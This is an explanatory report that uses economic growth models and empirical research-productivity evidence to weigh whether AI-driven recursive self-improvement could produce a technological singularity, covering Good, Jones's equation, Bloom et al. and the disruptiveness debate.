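# Diminishing returns, accumulated technology and the case for and against a technological singularity

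## What is claimed, and the growth equation both sides use

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technical progress becomes so fast that the human world changes beyond prediction. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence will cause it, because once machines can do the research that produces better machines, each advance would speed up the next. Sceptics answer that research gets harder as it goes on, and that this can cancel out the gains from better machines. Economists wrote down a formula for that trade-off in the 1990s, and people on both sides now use it.

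The word "singularity" is older than the AI version of the idea. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, repeats the remark and adds that von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind rather than superhuman intellect.

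### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good brought in the superhuman intellect. He sketched the idea in an anthology, The Scientist Speculates (1962): build a machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected science to develop explosively from there. The version that later writers cite comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs like this:

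1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

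The argument depends on repetition, which Good leaves implicit. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where one AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. Good gives no figure for how much better each machine is or how long each takes to build. His definition and his premise about design can both be true even if each machine takes longer to build than the last.

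### What writers mean by "singularity"

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". He used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, through AI, computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology, and called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected smarter entities to create still smarter ones on ever shorter time scales, but he considered superhuman intelligence more essential than speed. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might never happen, in a scenario that is one of the main objections to the idea. If engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex design work that better hardware demands, performance curves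 will level off, and what looks like a golden age will also be the end of progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasizes the pace of change. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that growth rates would remain mathematically finite but come to look "essentially vertical" to unenhanced humans.

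Others do mean infinity. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, opens *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) by describing the singularity as infinite progress in finite time. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity by a definite date. "Intelligence explosion" has also shifted in meaning. It ordinarily means rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors, but in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker and more practical idea that AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no increase in outside inputs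 such as human labour or computing power.

### Exponential, superexponential, infinite

Behind these definitions lie three claims about the shape of growth, and doubling times are the easiest way to tell them apart.

Under steady exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. A technology whose performance doubles every two years improves about a thousandfold in twenty years, but its growth rate is the same in every decade.

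Under superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Technology growing this way need not reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, two-thirds of a year and half a year, so that the nth doubling takes 2/n years. The sum of these times grows without limit, so technology stays finite at every date, although it eventually outpaces any exponential. Ord gives a similar example in which growth is 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the one after, and so on indefinitely. The resulting curve becomes very steep but has no vertical asymptote.

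Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord describes a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems work on making computers faster and therefore think faster after every success. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and by the end of year four infinitely many doublings have occurred. In general, if technology A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level to infinity. This integral is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A·log(A), where growth is superexponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

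Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Modellers who draw curves that reach infinity expect them to fit for a while and then fail. He also argues that the curves rely on treating improvement as continuous. In practice each round takes time, and if that time has a minimum, however short, infinity by a fixed date is impossible. Neither point rules out superexponential growth or a thousandfold improvement in a year.

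### What sceptics deny

Scepticism also comes in different versions, which people often confuse. With computer chips, for example, one critic may say that the next doubling of speed will need many more engineers than the last. Another may say that someone who uses a computer to write letters will hardly notice the doubling. A third may point out that nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom.

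The critic who counts engineers claims that discoveries become harder to make. If so, progress can continue as long as somebody keeps paying more for it. The critic who thinks of the letter-writer claims that each discovery changes less, which could be true even if discoveries were getting easier. Economists capture the effect of discoveries on output with a separate number. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) makes output per person proportional to A^σ, where A is the level of technology and σ (sigma) measures how strongly output responds to it. Doubling the technology raises output by 41% if σ is 1/2, but by only 7% if σ is 1/10. The claim that later inventions matter less than earlier ones means that σ falls as technology advances.

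The critic who mentions atoms claims that growth has a ceiling. Ord lists possible ceilings set by intelligence itself, available resources, silicon chips, neural networks as a method, and training data. Modelling a ceiling requires an extra term in the growth equation. Subtracting kA²/K from the right-hand side of the exponential rule dA/dt = kA, for example, gives an S-shaped curve that flattens out at level K. The height of the ceiling matters more than whether it exists, because a ceiling a million times above the present level would leave room for most of what singularity writers describe.

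### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones supplied the standard way to write down the claim that discoveries get harder. Earlier growth models implied that more research effort should mean faster growth, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted them. His modified equation is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

and its symbols mean the following:

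- **A** is the level of technology. For a whole economy that is productivity. For AI it is often the efficiency of the software, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given ability.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises, or the amount added per year.
- **R** is research effort, meaning all the people, computing power and (later) AI systems at work on the problem, combined in one number.
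- **δ** (delta) is a constant that sets how productive a unit of effort is to begin with.
- **λ** (lambda) is the duplication effect. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress per year. If λ is 1/2, it yields only 1.41 times as much, because researchers repeat one another's work and get in one another's way.
- **β** (beta) is the fishing-out effect: how much harder a further proportional improvement becomes as technology rises.

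Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). When β is above zero, a higher A lowers the growth rate.

β is a net figure. Existing technology helps researchers as well as leaving them harder problems, and β records the balance. When it lies between 0 and 1, a higher A still raises the absolute amount that a given team adds each year, though by too little to keep up the same percentage. Above 1, Jones notes, even the absolute gains get harder to achieve.

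The value of β also depends on how A is measured. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so programs whose Elo ratings rise linearly are improving exponentially on the basic measure. An estimate of β for software efficiency therefore cannot simply be applied to "intelligence".

### Three regimes under constant effort

Suppose R is constant, meaning that the number of researchers and their ability never change. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If β is exactly zero, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next proportional advance easier, so the growth rate rises and A reaches infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same boundaries using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity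 caused by a 1% change in another. Growth speeds up by itself when a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1−β when R is constant.

A rule about doubling times follows. During the climb from 2A to 4A, the growth rate at every point is 2^(−β) times what it was at the corresponding point between A and 2A. Each doubling therefore takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next three go as follows:

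| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 3.75 years |
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years | 5.7 years | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 30 years |

When β = −1, the arithmetic is the same as Solomonoff's and reaches infinity in year four. When β = 1, ten doublings take about 2,000 years, compared with 20 years when β = 0. But as Ord observes, diminishing returns of this form cannot halt growth by themselves, however large β is.

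Jones takes β to be positive and sees both American growth and the history of computer chips as evidence. If he is right, growth slows when the number of researchers stays fixed, and past growth stayed steady because research effort kept rising.

### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Each of Good's machines is a better designer than the last, so effort R rises with A and the constant-effort table no longer applies. But the equation still includes A^(−β), so the design problems may also get harder, and the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

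Suppose each generation of machine is twice as good at design as its predecessor, and the first redesign takes a year. If each redesign requires one and a half times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. The tenth then takes about four weeks, and an infinite series of redesigns takes four years in total. If each redesign instead requires three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long as the previous one. The tenth then takes 38 years, and the first ten together take more than a century.

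Every step of Good's argument up to the word "unquestionably" holds in both cases. The machines surpass their makers, design better machines, and eventually leave human intelligence far behind, but only the easier design problem produces an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good, and add that an explosion may also fail to occur if some input other than design ability becomes a bottleneck. An explosion is therefore possible but not certain, and whether to expect one is a question of measurement.

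In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist and singularity enthusiast Hans Moravec assumes that every equal addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a constant number of humans add knowledge steadily, computers improve exponentially. Once computers create the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their own speed, his assumptions lead to infinite speed at a definite date. In Jones's terms, Moravec assumes that λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning no duplicated work and no fishing out.

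### The return to research

Much of the later dispute depends on the ratio λ/β, the return to research. It is the percentage improvement in technology that each 1% increase in research effort eventually produces. When technology grows at a steady rate, R^λ · A^(−β) must stay constant, so A rises in proportion to R^(λ/β). If λ/β is 1/2 and effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year.

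The definition refers to the eventual effect of extra research. Suppose λ is 1, β is 2, and a government doubles an otherwise constant research workforce. The growth rate doubles immediately, then falls as the problems get harder. In the long run, technology is about 41% more advanced than it would otherwise have been at the same date. A burst of progress just after research effort jumps is therefore poor evidence of a high return.

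The letter r stands for two different quantities in the original papers. Ord uses it for the power to which A is raised in dA/dt = kA^r, which equals 1+λ−β in his version with AI researchers. Other writers use it for λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because acceleration begins when either passes 1, but with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 while λ/β is 2. In this report, the return to research is always written as λ/β.

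## Why new ideas take more effort to find

In Jones's equation, a positive β means that each further percentage improvement takes more work than the last. The usual explanation is that researchers make the easy and valuable discoveries first. This can happen even if researchers remain just as able, as long as a field has a limited stock of discoveries, some yield more for the effort than others, and researchers can tell roughly which ones do.

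### A field with a hundred discoveries

The AI researcher François Chollet built a small simulation of this process in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). A new scientific field has 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort, both drawn at random between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 points of effort to use over a career. Each picks the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

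The fall happens only because researchers choose the best discoveries first. If they picked at random, each would contribute roughly 100 points until no discoveries were left. Real fields probably lie somewhere between perfect and random choice, because researchers can't see the value and cost of every discovery in advance.

Chollet's figures don't support his conclusion that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, and that exponentially growing resources therefore produce only linear progress. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, but the second achieves 39% of the first's and the third achieves 79% of the second's. The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) are close to what they would be if total impact grew as the square root of total effort (801, 1,133 and 1,387). With his random distributions, total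 impact roughly follows this pattern until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the impact possible in the field.

If A is total impact, the square-root rule is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 2, so the return to research, λ/β, is 1/2. When research effort grows exponentially, progress then also grows exponentially, at half the rate, as long as the field still has plenty of ideas left to find.

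The same correction changes Chollet's argument about self-improving AI. He imagined an AI that rewrites itself after every discovery so that it makes the next one faster. Because he assumed that the impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor, their total impact and the AI's speed both have a ceiling, and its progress falls towards zero. Under the square-root rule, an AI whose research effort rises in proportion to A would improve by the same absolute amount each year. Its progress would continue without exploding, because each doubling would take longer than the last. Chollet allowed that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available.

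He chose uniform random distributions because he had no data, and he told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog. In a note added later, he pointed to a survey of scientists as the missing evidence.

### Asking scientists

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen ran that survey for a 2018 essay in The Atlantic. As the economist Matt Clancy describes in *Science is getting harder*, they showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might choose between the Compton effect, which won the prize in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated, for each decade, how often the scientists picked its discoveries.

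ArtsJournal's digest of the essay, *We're Spending More On Scientific Research*, reports that scientists judged the most important breakthroughs to have come at a near-constant rate over the past century, while the time and money going into science rose enormously. Each breakthrough therefore took far more time and money than before.

The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by 2018, too few to judge the decade, according to an extract from *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) on the blog Marginal Revolution. Collison and Nielsen took this shortage as a bad sign in itself. Clancy adds that before the 1970s about 90% of awards went to papers less than twenty years old, and that by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. But the wait for a prize would also lengthen if more discoveries deserved one, because the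 number of prizes is nearly fixed.

The survey also doesn't cover the many useful discoveries that are never contenders for a Nobel Prize, and it can't be used to estimate β. A steady flow of breakthroughs would mean exponential progress if each one improved a field by the same percentage, and linear progress if each added the same fixed amount. Scientists' rankings of pairs of discoveries don't show which is true. Estimating β requires fields where both progress and effort can be measured.

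### Counting researchers and results

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage rate of progress, as many growth models assume. It covers computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. Its co-author Charles Jones also wrote the growth equation.

Their 2017 working paper sets out the calculation and detailed results. They generally measured effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. They generally measured output as the annual percentage growth of whatever the research was meant to improve. Research productivity is output divided by effort, so it halves if twice as many researchers produce the same 2% annual improvement.

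The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a growth rate of 35% a year. The number of researchers needed to maintain that pace rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by an average of about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009. Research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, according to a 2025 essay on the research in the magazine Asterisk. Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity twice for each crop. It fell by between 3.3% and 9.9% a year in seven of the eight calculations and rose by 1.3% a year in the other, which was for cotton.

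In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as years of life saved per scientific publication or per clinical trial. For heart disease, it fell by 3.7% a year per publication and 7.2% per trial. For breast cancer it fell by 6.1% and 10.1%, and for all cancers together by 0.6% and 5.7%, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. The number of new drugs per unit of effort fell by 3.5% a year. The decline wasn't continuous, since research productivity in both cancer categories rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder.

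**Firms.** Bloom and colleagues also examined American public companies that report research spending. They treated growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker as signs of new ideas. Among the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales, fell 9.2-fold. About 12% of these firms became more productive at research. This is the weakest of the measures, because a company can also gain or lose sales through advertising, mergers or a rival's troubles.

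"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of research across the whole economy by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital can't account for. Research effort in the United States rose 23-fold after the 1930s, and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of the fall reflects the rise in effort, since slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

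### The ratio test

These falls show that β is above zero in almost every case. They don't show that the return to research is low, although people often read them that way. To find the return, recall that R^λ · A^(−β) stays constant when progress is steady. Call the growth rate of effort g_R and the growth rate of technology g_A. Rising effort pushes the product up at a rate of λ · g_R, and rising difficulty pulls it down at a rate of β · g_A. For the two to cancel, λ · g_R must equal β · g_A, which gives

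λ/β = g_A / g_R

This makes it possible to estimate the return to research without knowing λ or β separately.

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew by 35% a year, about five times as fast. Effort doubled a little over four times while density doubled more than twenty times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density.

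For the whole economy, technology grew by about 1.5% a year and effort by 4.3%, a ratio of about 0.35. This ratio is too high as an estimate of λ/β because growth slowed a little over the period, and rising difficulty hadn't yet had its full effect on growth. Bloom and colleagues allowed for the slowdown by comparing technology with research productivity directly. They assumed a λ of 1 and estimated a β of 3.4, so λ/β is about 0.3.

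This table gives the 2017 estimates of β and the λ/β that each implies. Where a row has two figures, they come from the two calculations for each crop or from the different measures of a firm's growth.

| Case | Annual change in research productivity | β (with λ = 1) | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 | 0.2 or 0.3 |
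| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.4 or no diminishing returns |
| Public firms, three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and by 6.2% a year in the second calculation for corn. Despite these similar rates, a 1% increase in research effort eventually led to about 5% more transistors but only about 0.2% more corn.

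When progress is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. The rate of decline therefore reflects how quickly companies and governments expanded research, which they do for many reasons. Bloom and colleagues think the chip industry took on so many researchers because better chips were useful almost everywhere, which made the extra cost worth paying. High returns to research can thus attract so much of it that an industry's research productivity falls sharply.

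Sceptics who cite the 18-fold rise in chip researchers are right that constant effort wouldn't have kept Moore's law going. But the same data put λ/β far above 1, the level that matters when technology supplies its own research effort. Chip density is only one measure of one technology, and AI software needs its own estimate. This test also assumes that research effort produced all of the progress, which past growth rates alone can't verify.

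### Are the measurements right?

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, because the same data give opposite results under different definitions. If an idea is defined as a fixed percentage increase in the number of transistors, chip researchers became 18 times less productive. If it is defined as a fixed number of added transistors, they became about 64,000 times more productive, because the industry was adding over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

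Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They chose the percentage definition for convenience, and they wrote that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. That is the right question for a debate about accelerating growth, because a fixed number of extra transistors that made a huge difference to a chip in 1971 would be imperceptible today.

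Guzey and colleagues make a stronger objection when they point out that Bloom and colleagues measure progress differently from case to case. Bloom and colleagues counted added years of life in medicine because life expectancy rises in a roughly straight line, but they used percentages for crop yields and American productivity, which Guzey and colleagues argue have also risen in roughly straight lines. This makes the cases hard to compare and is a good reason not to treat them as repeated measurements of one law. But it doesn't show that research productivity has been constant for crops or the economy. If the amount added each year stays the same while the number of researchers multiplies, output per researcher falls whether output is measured in absolute amounts or percentages.

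The ratio λ/β depends on how A is measured, because β does. If an engineer counts the transistors that fit along a millimetre of chip, instead of in a square millimetre, the same history gives growth of about 17% a year and a λ/β of about 2.5, half the earlier figure.

Total factor productivity has more serious problems. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The measure also misses most of the value of free products. Wikipedia helped to replace an encyclopaedia that people paid for, so economic statistics can show a loss even though readers benefited.

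These are good reasons to distrust the measure over a decade or in a single country, but only an enormous error could explain the long-run result. Effort rose 23-fold, so if research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have risen from around 1.5% a year to around 35%, which nobody could have overlooked. Raising λ/β to 1 would take a smaller error, though still a large one. Technology would have had to grow as fast as effort, at 4.3% a year, and after eighty years it would have been nine times as advanced as the statistics show.

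Guzey and colleagues also dispute the count of chip researchers. Bloom and colleagues had calculated that effort rose only 8-fold if they left out research the same companies did on other products. Guzey and colleagues halve that figure to allow for the spread of semiconductors into solar cells, sensors and other uses. They then add guesses about a fall in the average talent of chip researchers and the growing bureaucracy of ageing firms, and end up with chip ideas becoming twice as easy to find. They call this a hypothetical exercise and consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant.

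Sceptics of a singularity may not notice that these corrections all raise λ/β. The ratio for chips is about 7 if research effort rose 8-fold, and nearly 11 if it rose 4-fold. If Bloom and colleagues overcounted chip researchers, the fishing-out effect was even weaker than they thought.

### Scarce ideas or bad institutions?

Research productivity could also fall because organisations have got worse at doing research or using the results. In *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (extract posted by the Lifeboat Foundation), Collison and Nielsen thought the decline they found called for "a large-scale institutional response". Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Whether institutions are the cause matters for forecasts, because people can reform them and AI researchers might not need the same ones.

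*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent challenge. It separates how much research it takes to produce an idea from how much growth an idea produces, which Bloom and colleagues had measured together. According to Jerry Coughter's summary for the American innovation-policy group SSTI, the data link US Census records on businesses to patents, research spending, jobs and sales from 1977 to 2021.

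The first step, from research to ideas, shows no general decline when patents are used to measure ideas. Average patents per unit of research input rose, and patents responded to extra research at least as strongly as before. Firms whose patents grew faster also still had faster growth in output per worker. Fort and colleagues did find a decline in the average growth that remained after they accounted for patents. They interpret this to mean that innovation still supports growth as well as it did four decades ago, and that something else is holding firms back.

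According to the Asterisk essay, which discusses an earlier version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977, although the data were too variable to be sure of any increase. Breakthrough patents, defined as those whose wording is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones, tripled per research dollar. But the average patent became less valuable to stock-market investors. The essay's explanation is that more productive firms no longer take business from less productive ones. It suggests that better seeds, for example, might not raise average yields if farmers didn't know about them or thought them too risky to plant.

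How much this changes depends on what a patent measures. A company may file more patents because it has more ideas, or because its lawyers split each idea into more patents. Similar wording in later patents shows that an invention was influential, but is weak evidence of how much it improved anything. The patent record suggests a β near zero if each patent represents the same percentage improvement. But if each adds a fixed amount to knowledge, steady patenting is compatible with percentage growth that keeps getting harder.

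Market failure is also a poor explanation for chips. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, so their discoveries plainly reached the market, but this still took 18 times as many researchers. Market failure is a more plausible explanation for the whole economy, where part of the 41-fold fall may come from trouble in spreading good ideas. If so, the return to research in producing ideas is higher than 0.3.

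Poor management within research is harder to rule out, but to explain the decline it would have to affect chip companies, seed breeders and medical researchers alike, and to have grown worse for decades. It would also have to affect more than one country, since the blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up that used the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern. Fishing out is a simpler explanation, but a general drift towards bureaucracy could also explain the pattern, as could the longer training and larger teams that modern research needs. The measured β combines all of these effects. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) still describes the decline as disputed, and counts at least five measures of research productivity that don't rise and fall together.

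### Do new fields reset the count?

Ideas could become harder to find within every field and still become easier to find overall, if each field supplied tools for opening the next. Guzey and colleagues observe that an economist studying whether ideas were getting harder to find a century or two ago would have looked at mechanical gears or electrical relays, and could not have foreseen the transistor.

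Chollet answered this by treating new fields as another pool of discoveries, in which the most fruitful are found first and the rest get harder to find. But he supported his answer with the same kind of model and no data, and nobody knows how many fields remain undiscovered.

Bloom and colleagues tested the possibility with figures for the whole economy, which cover new fields as well as old ones. They imagined an extreme case in which no product improves and all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product. Even then, a constant number of researchers should keep growth constant if new kinds are no harder to invent than before. The United States needed 23 times as many researchers to keep growth constant, even though semiconductors and gene editing emerged during the period.

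This argument has one gap. Almost all of the extra researchers may have gone into improving existing products, while the number working on entirely new ones stayed the same. In that case, new fields could be as easy to open as ever. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because they see no reason why the number working on new products would stay the same as the total number of researchers grew, but they don't have a count of researchers that would settle the question.

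American research productivity was slightly higher in the 1990s than in the 1980s because productivity growth rose by more than research effort did as the "new economy" of computing took hold. Research productivity then fell again, and by the 2000s it was 1.7 times lower than in the 1980s.

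## How existing knowledge and systems raise the cost of the next step

Progress can take more effort over time even if good ideas remain plentiful. Researchers have to learn what others have already found, make sense of growing detail, and improve machines whose parts depend on one another. The β that Bloom and colleagues estimated combines these difficulties with any shortage of easy discoveries. Separating them matters because AI systems doing research might avoid some and not others.

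### The burden of knowledge

Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, adds that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation.)

Knowledge can't change hands as quickly as a machine can, because each person is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. As the stock of knowledge grows, inventors can study for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. The microprocessor needed several people for this reason. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin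 was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999, and got the ages of about 55,000 inventors from a public website of birthdays. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors per patent, and team size rose in all 36 technical categories. Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

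Fields with more to learn had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about age 29. Jones argues that people avoid careers that demand extra years of study for the same income, so those who enter a field with more to learn master a smaller part of it.

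In his growth model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in the same way as fishing out. But the trends he measured look too small to explain most of the fall in American research productivity, which was 5.3% a year. If a career runs from age 29 to 65, the rising starting age shortens it by only about 0.2% a year. If larger teams achieve no more per patent than smaller ones did, the growth in team size lowers productivity by another 1.2% a year. Together these account for about a quarter of the fall. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and narrow expertise may reduce productivity in ways that team size doesn't capture. The trends may also have other causes, such as employers demanding more qualifications or companies listing more names on each patent.

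### Does new work replace old work?

The climb gets longer only if new knowledge adds to the old. When a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, students can skip what it replaced. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure how often this happens by looking at citations. To score a paper, they take everything published in the next five years that cites the paper or any of its references, and count three groups:

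- **F** is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- **B** is the number that cite both.
- **K** is the number that cite only its references.

The score, called the CD index, is (F − B)/(F + B + K). For ten later papers, with F = 5, B = 2 and K = 3, the score is 0.3. The index runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that disrupts it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which displaced Linus Pauling's triple helix, scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons also led to a Nobel Prize, but it built on existing theorems and scores −0.22.

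Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine and from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications. The number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant while the total number of works multiplied. Park and colleagues doubted that a shortage of easy discoveries caused the decline, because different fields would be unlikely to run out of them at similar rates.

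A fault in the data would also affect different fields in similar ways, and Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue that there is one in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database records no references for a paper, B and K must both be zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries were common in early records and became rarer. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 from the published histograms, although they were still included in the averages. Without them, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked the original documents for samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references.

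Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of their critics' sample wasn't research. It included millions of editorials and other commentary, and 26 Dr. Seuss books. They also applied the critics' statistical correction to their own data and still found a decline in disruptiveness of 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They consider this large, because the average paper scores about 0.09 less than a Nobel-winning one. But the original declines were 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, so the correction removes roughly four-fifths of the decline for papers and about half for patents. The comparison is approximate because the corrected figures also adjust for changing citation habits.

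Nature published the critique on 12 August 2026, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all*. The critique now had a milder title, in which artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, and Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) repeat that wording in the heading of their published reply. Vrije Universiteit Brussel still says, in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*, that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that a large one remains. They disagree partly over how to judge the remaining decline, which is small compared with the original result but still statistically significant. Licensing restrictions prevented Park and colleagues from releasing all of their data, and Curry and Waltman (2026) argue in *Disruption eruption* that the dispute shows this kind of research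 needs to be more open.

Other evidence mostly points to some decline in disruptiveness. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline, including some that compared car models or the sound of Brazilian forró music instead of using citations. The list isn't independent, because its compilers include Park, Leahey and Funk, and they found the studies by tracing citations to four papers, two of them partly their own work. It includes exceptions, such as AI research after 2014. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

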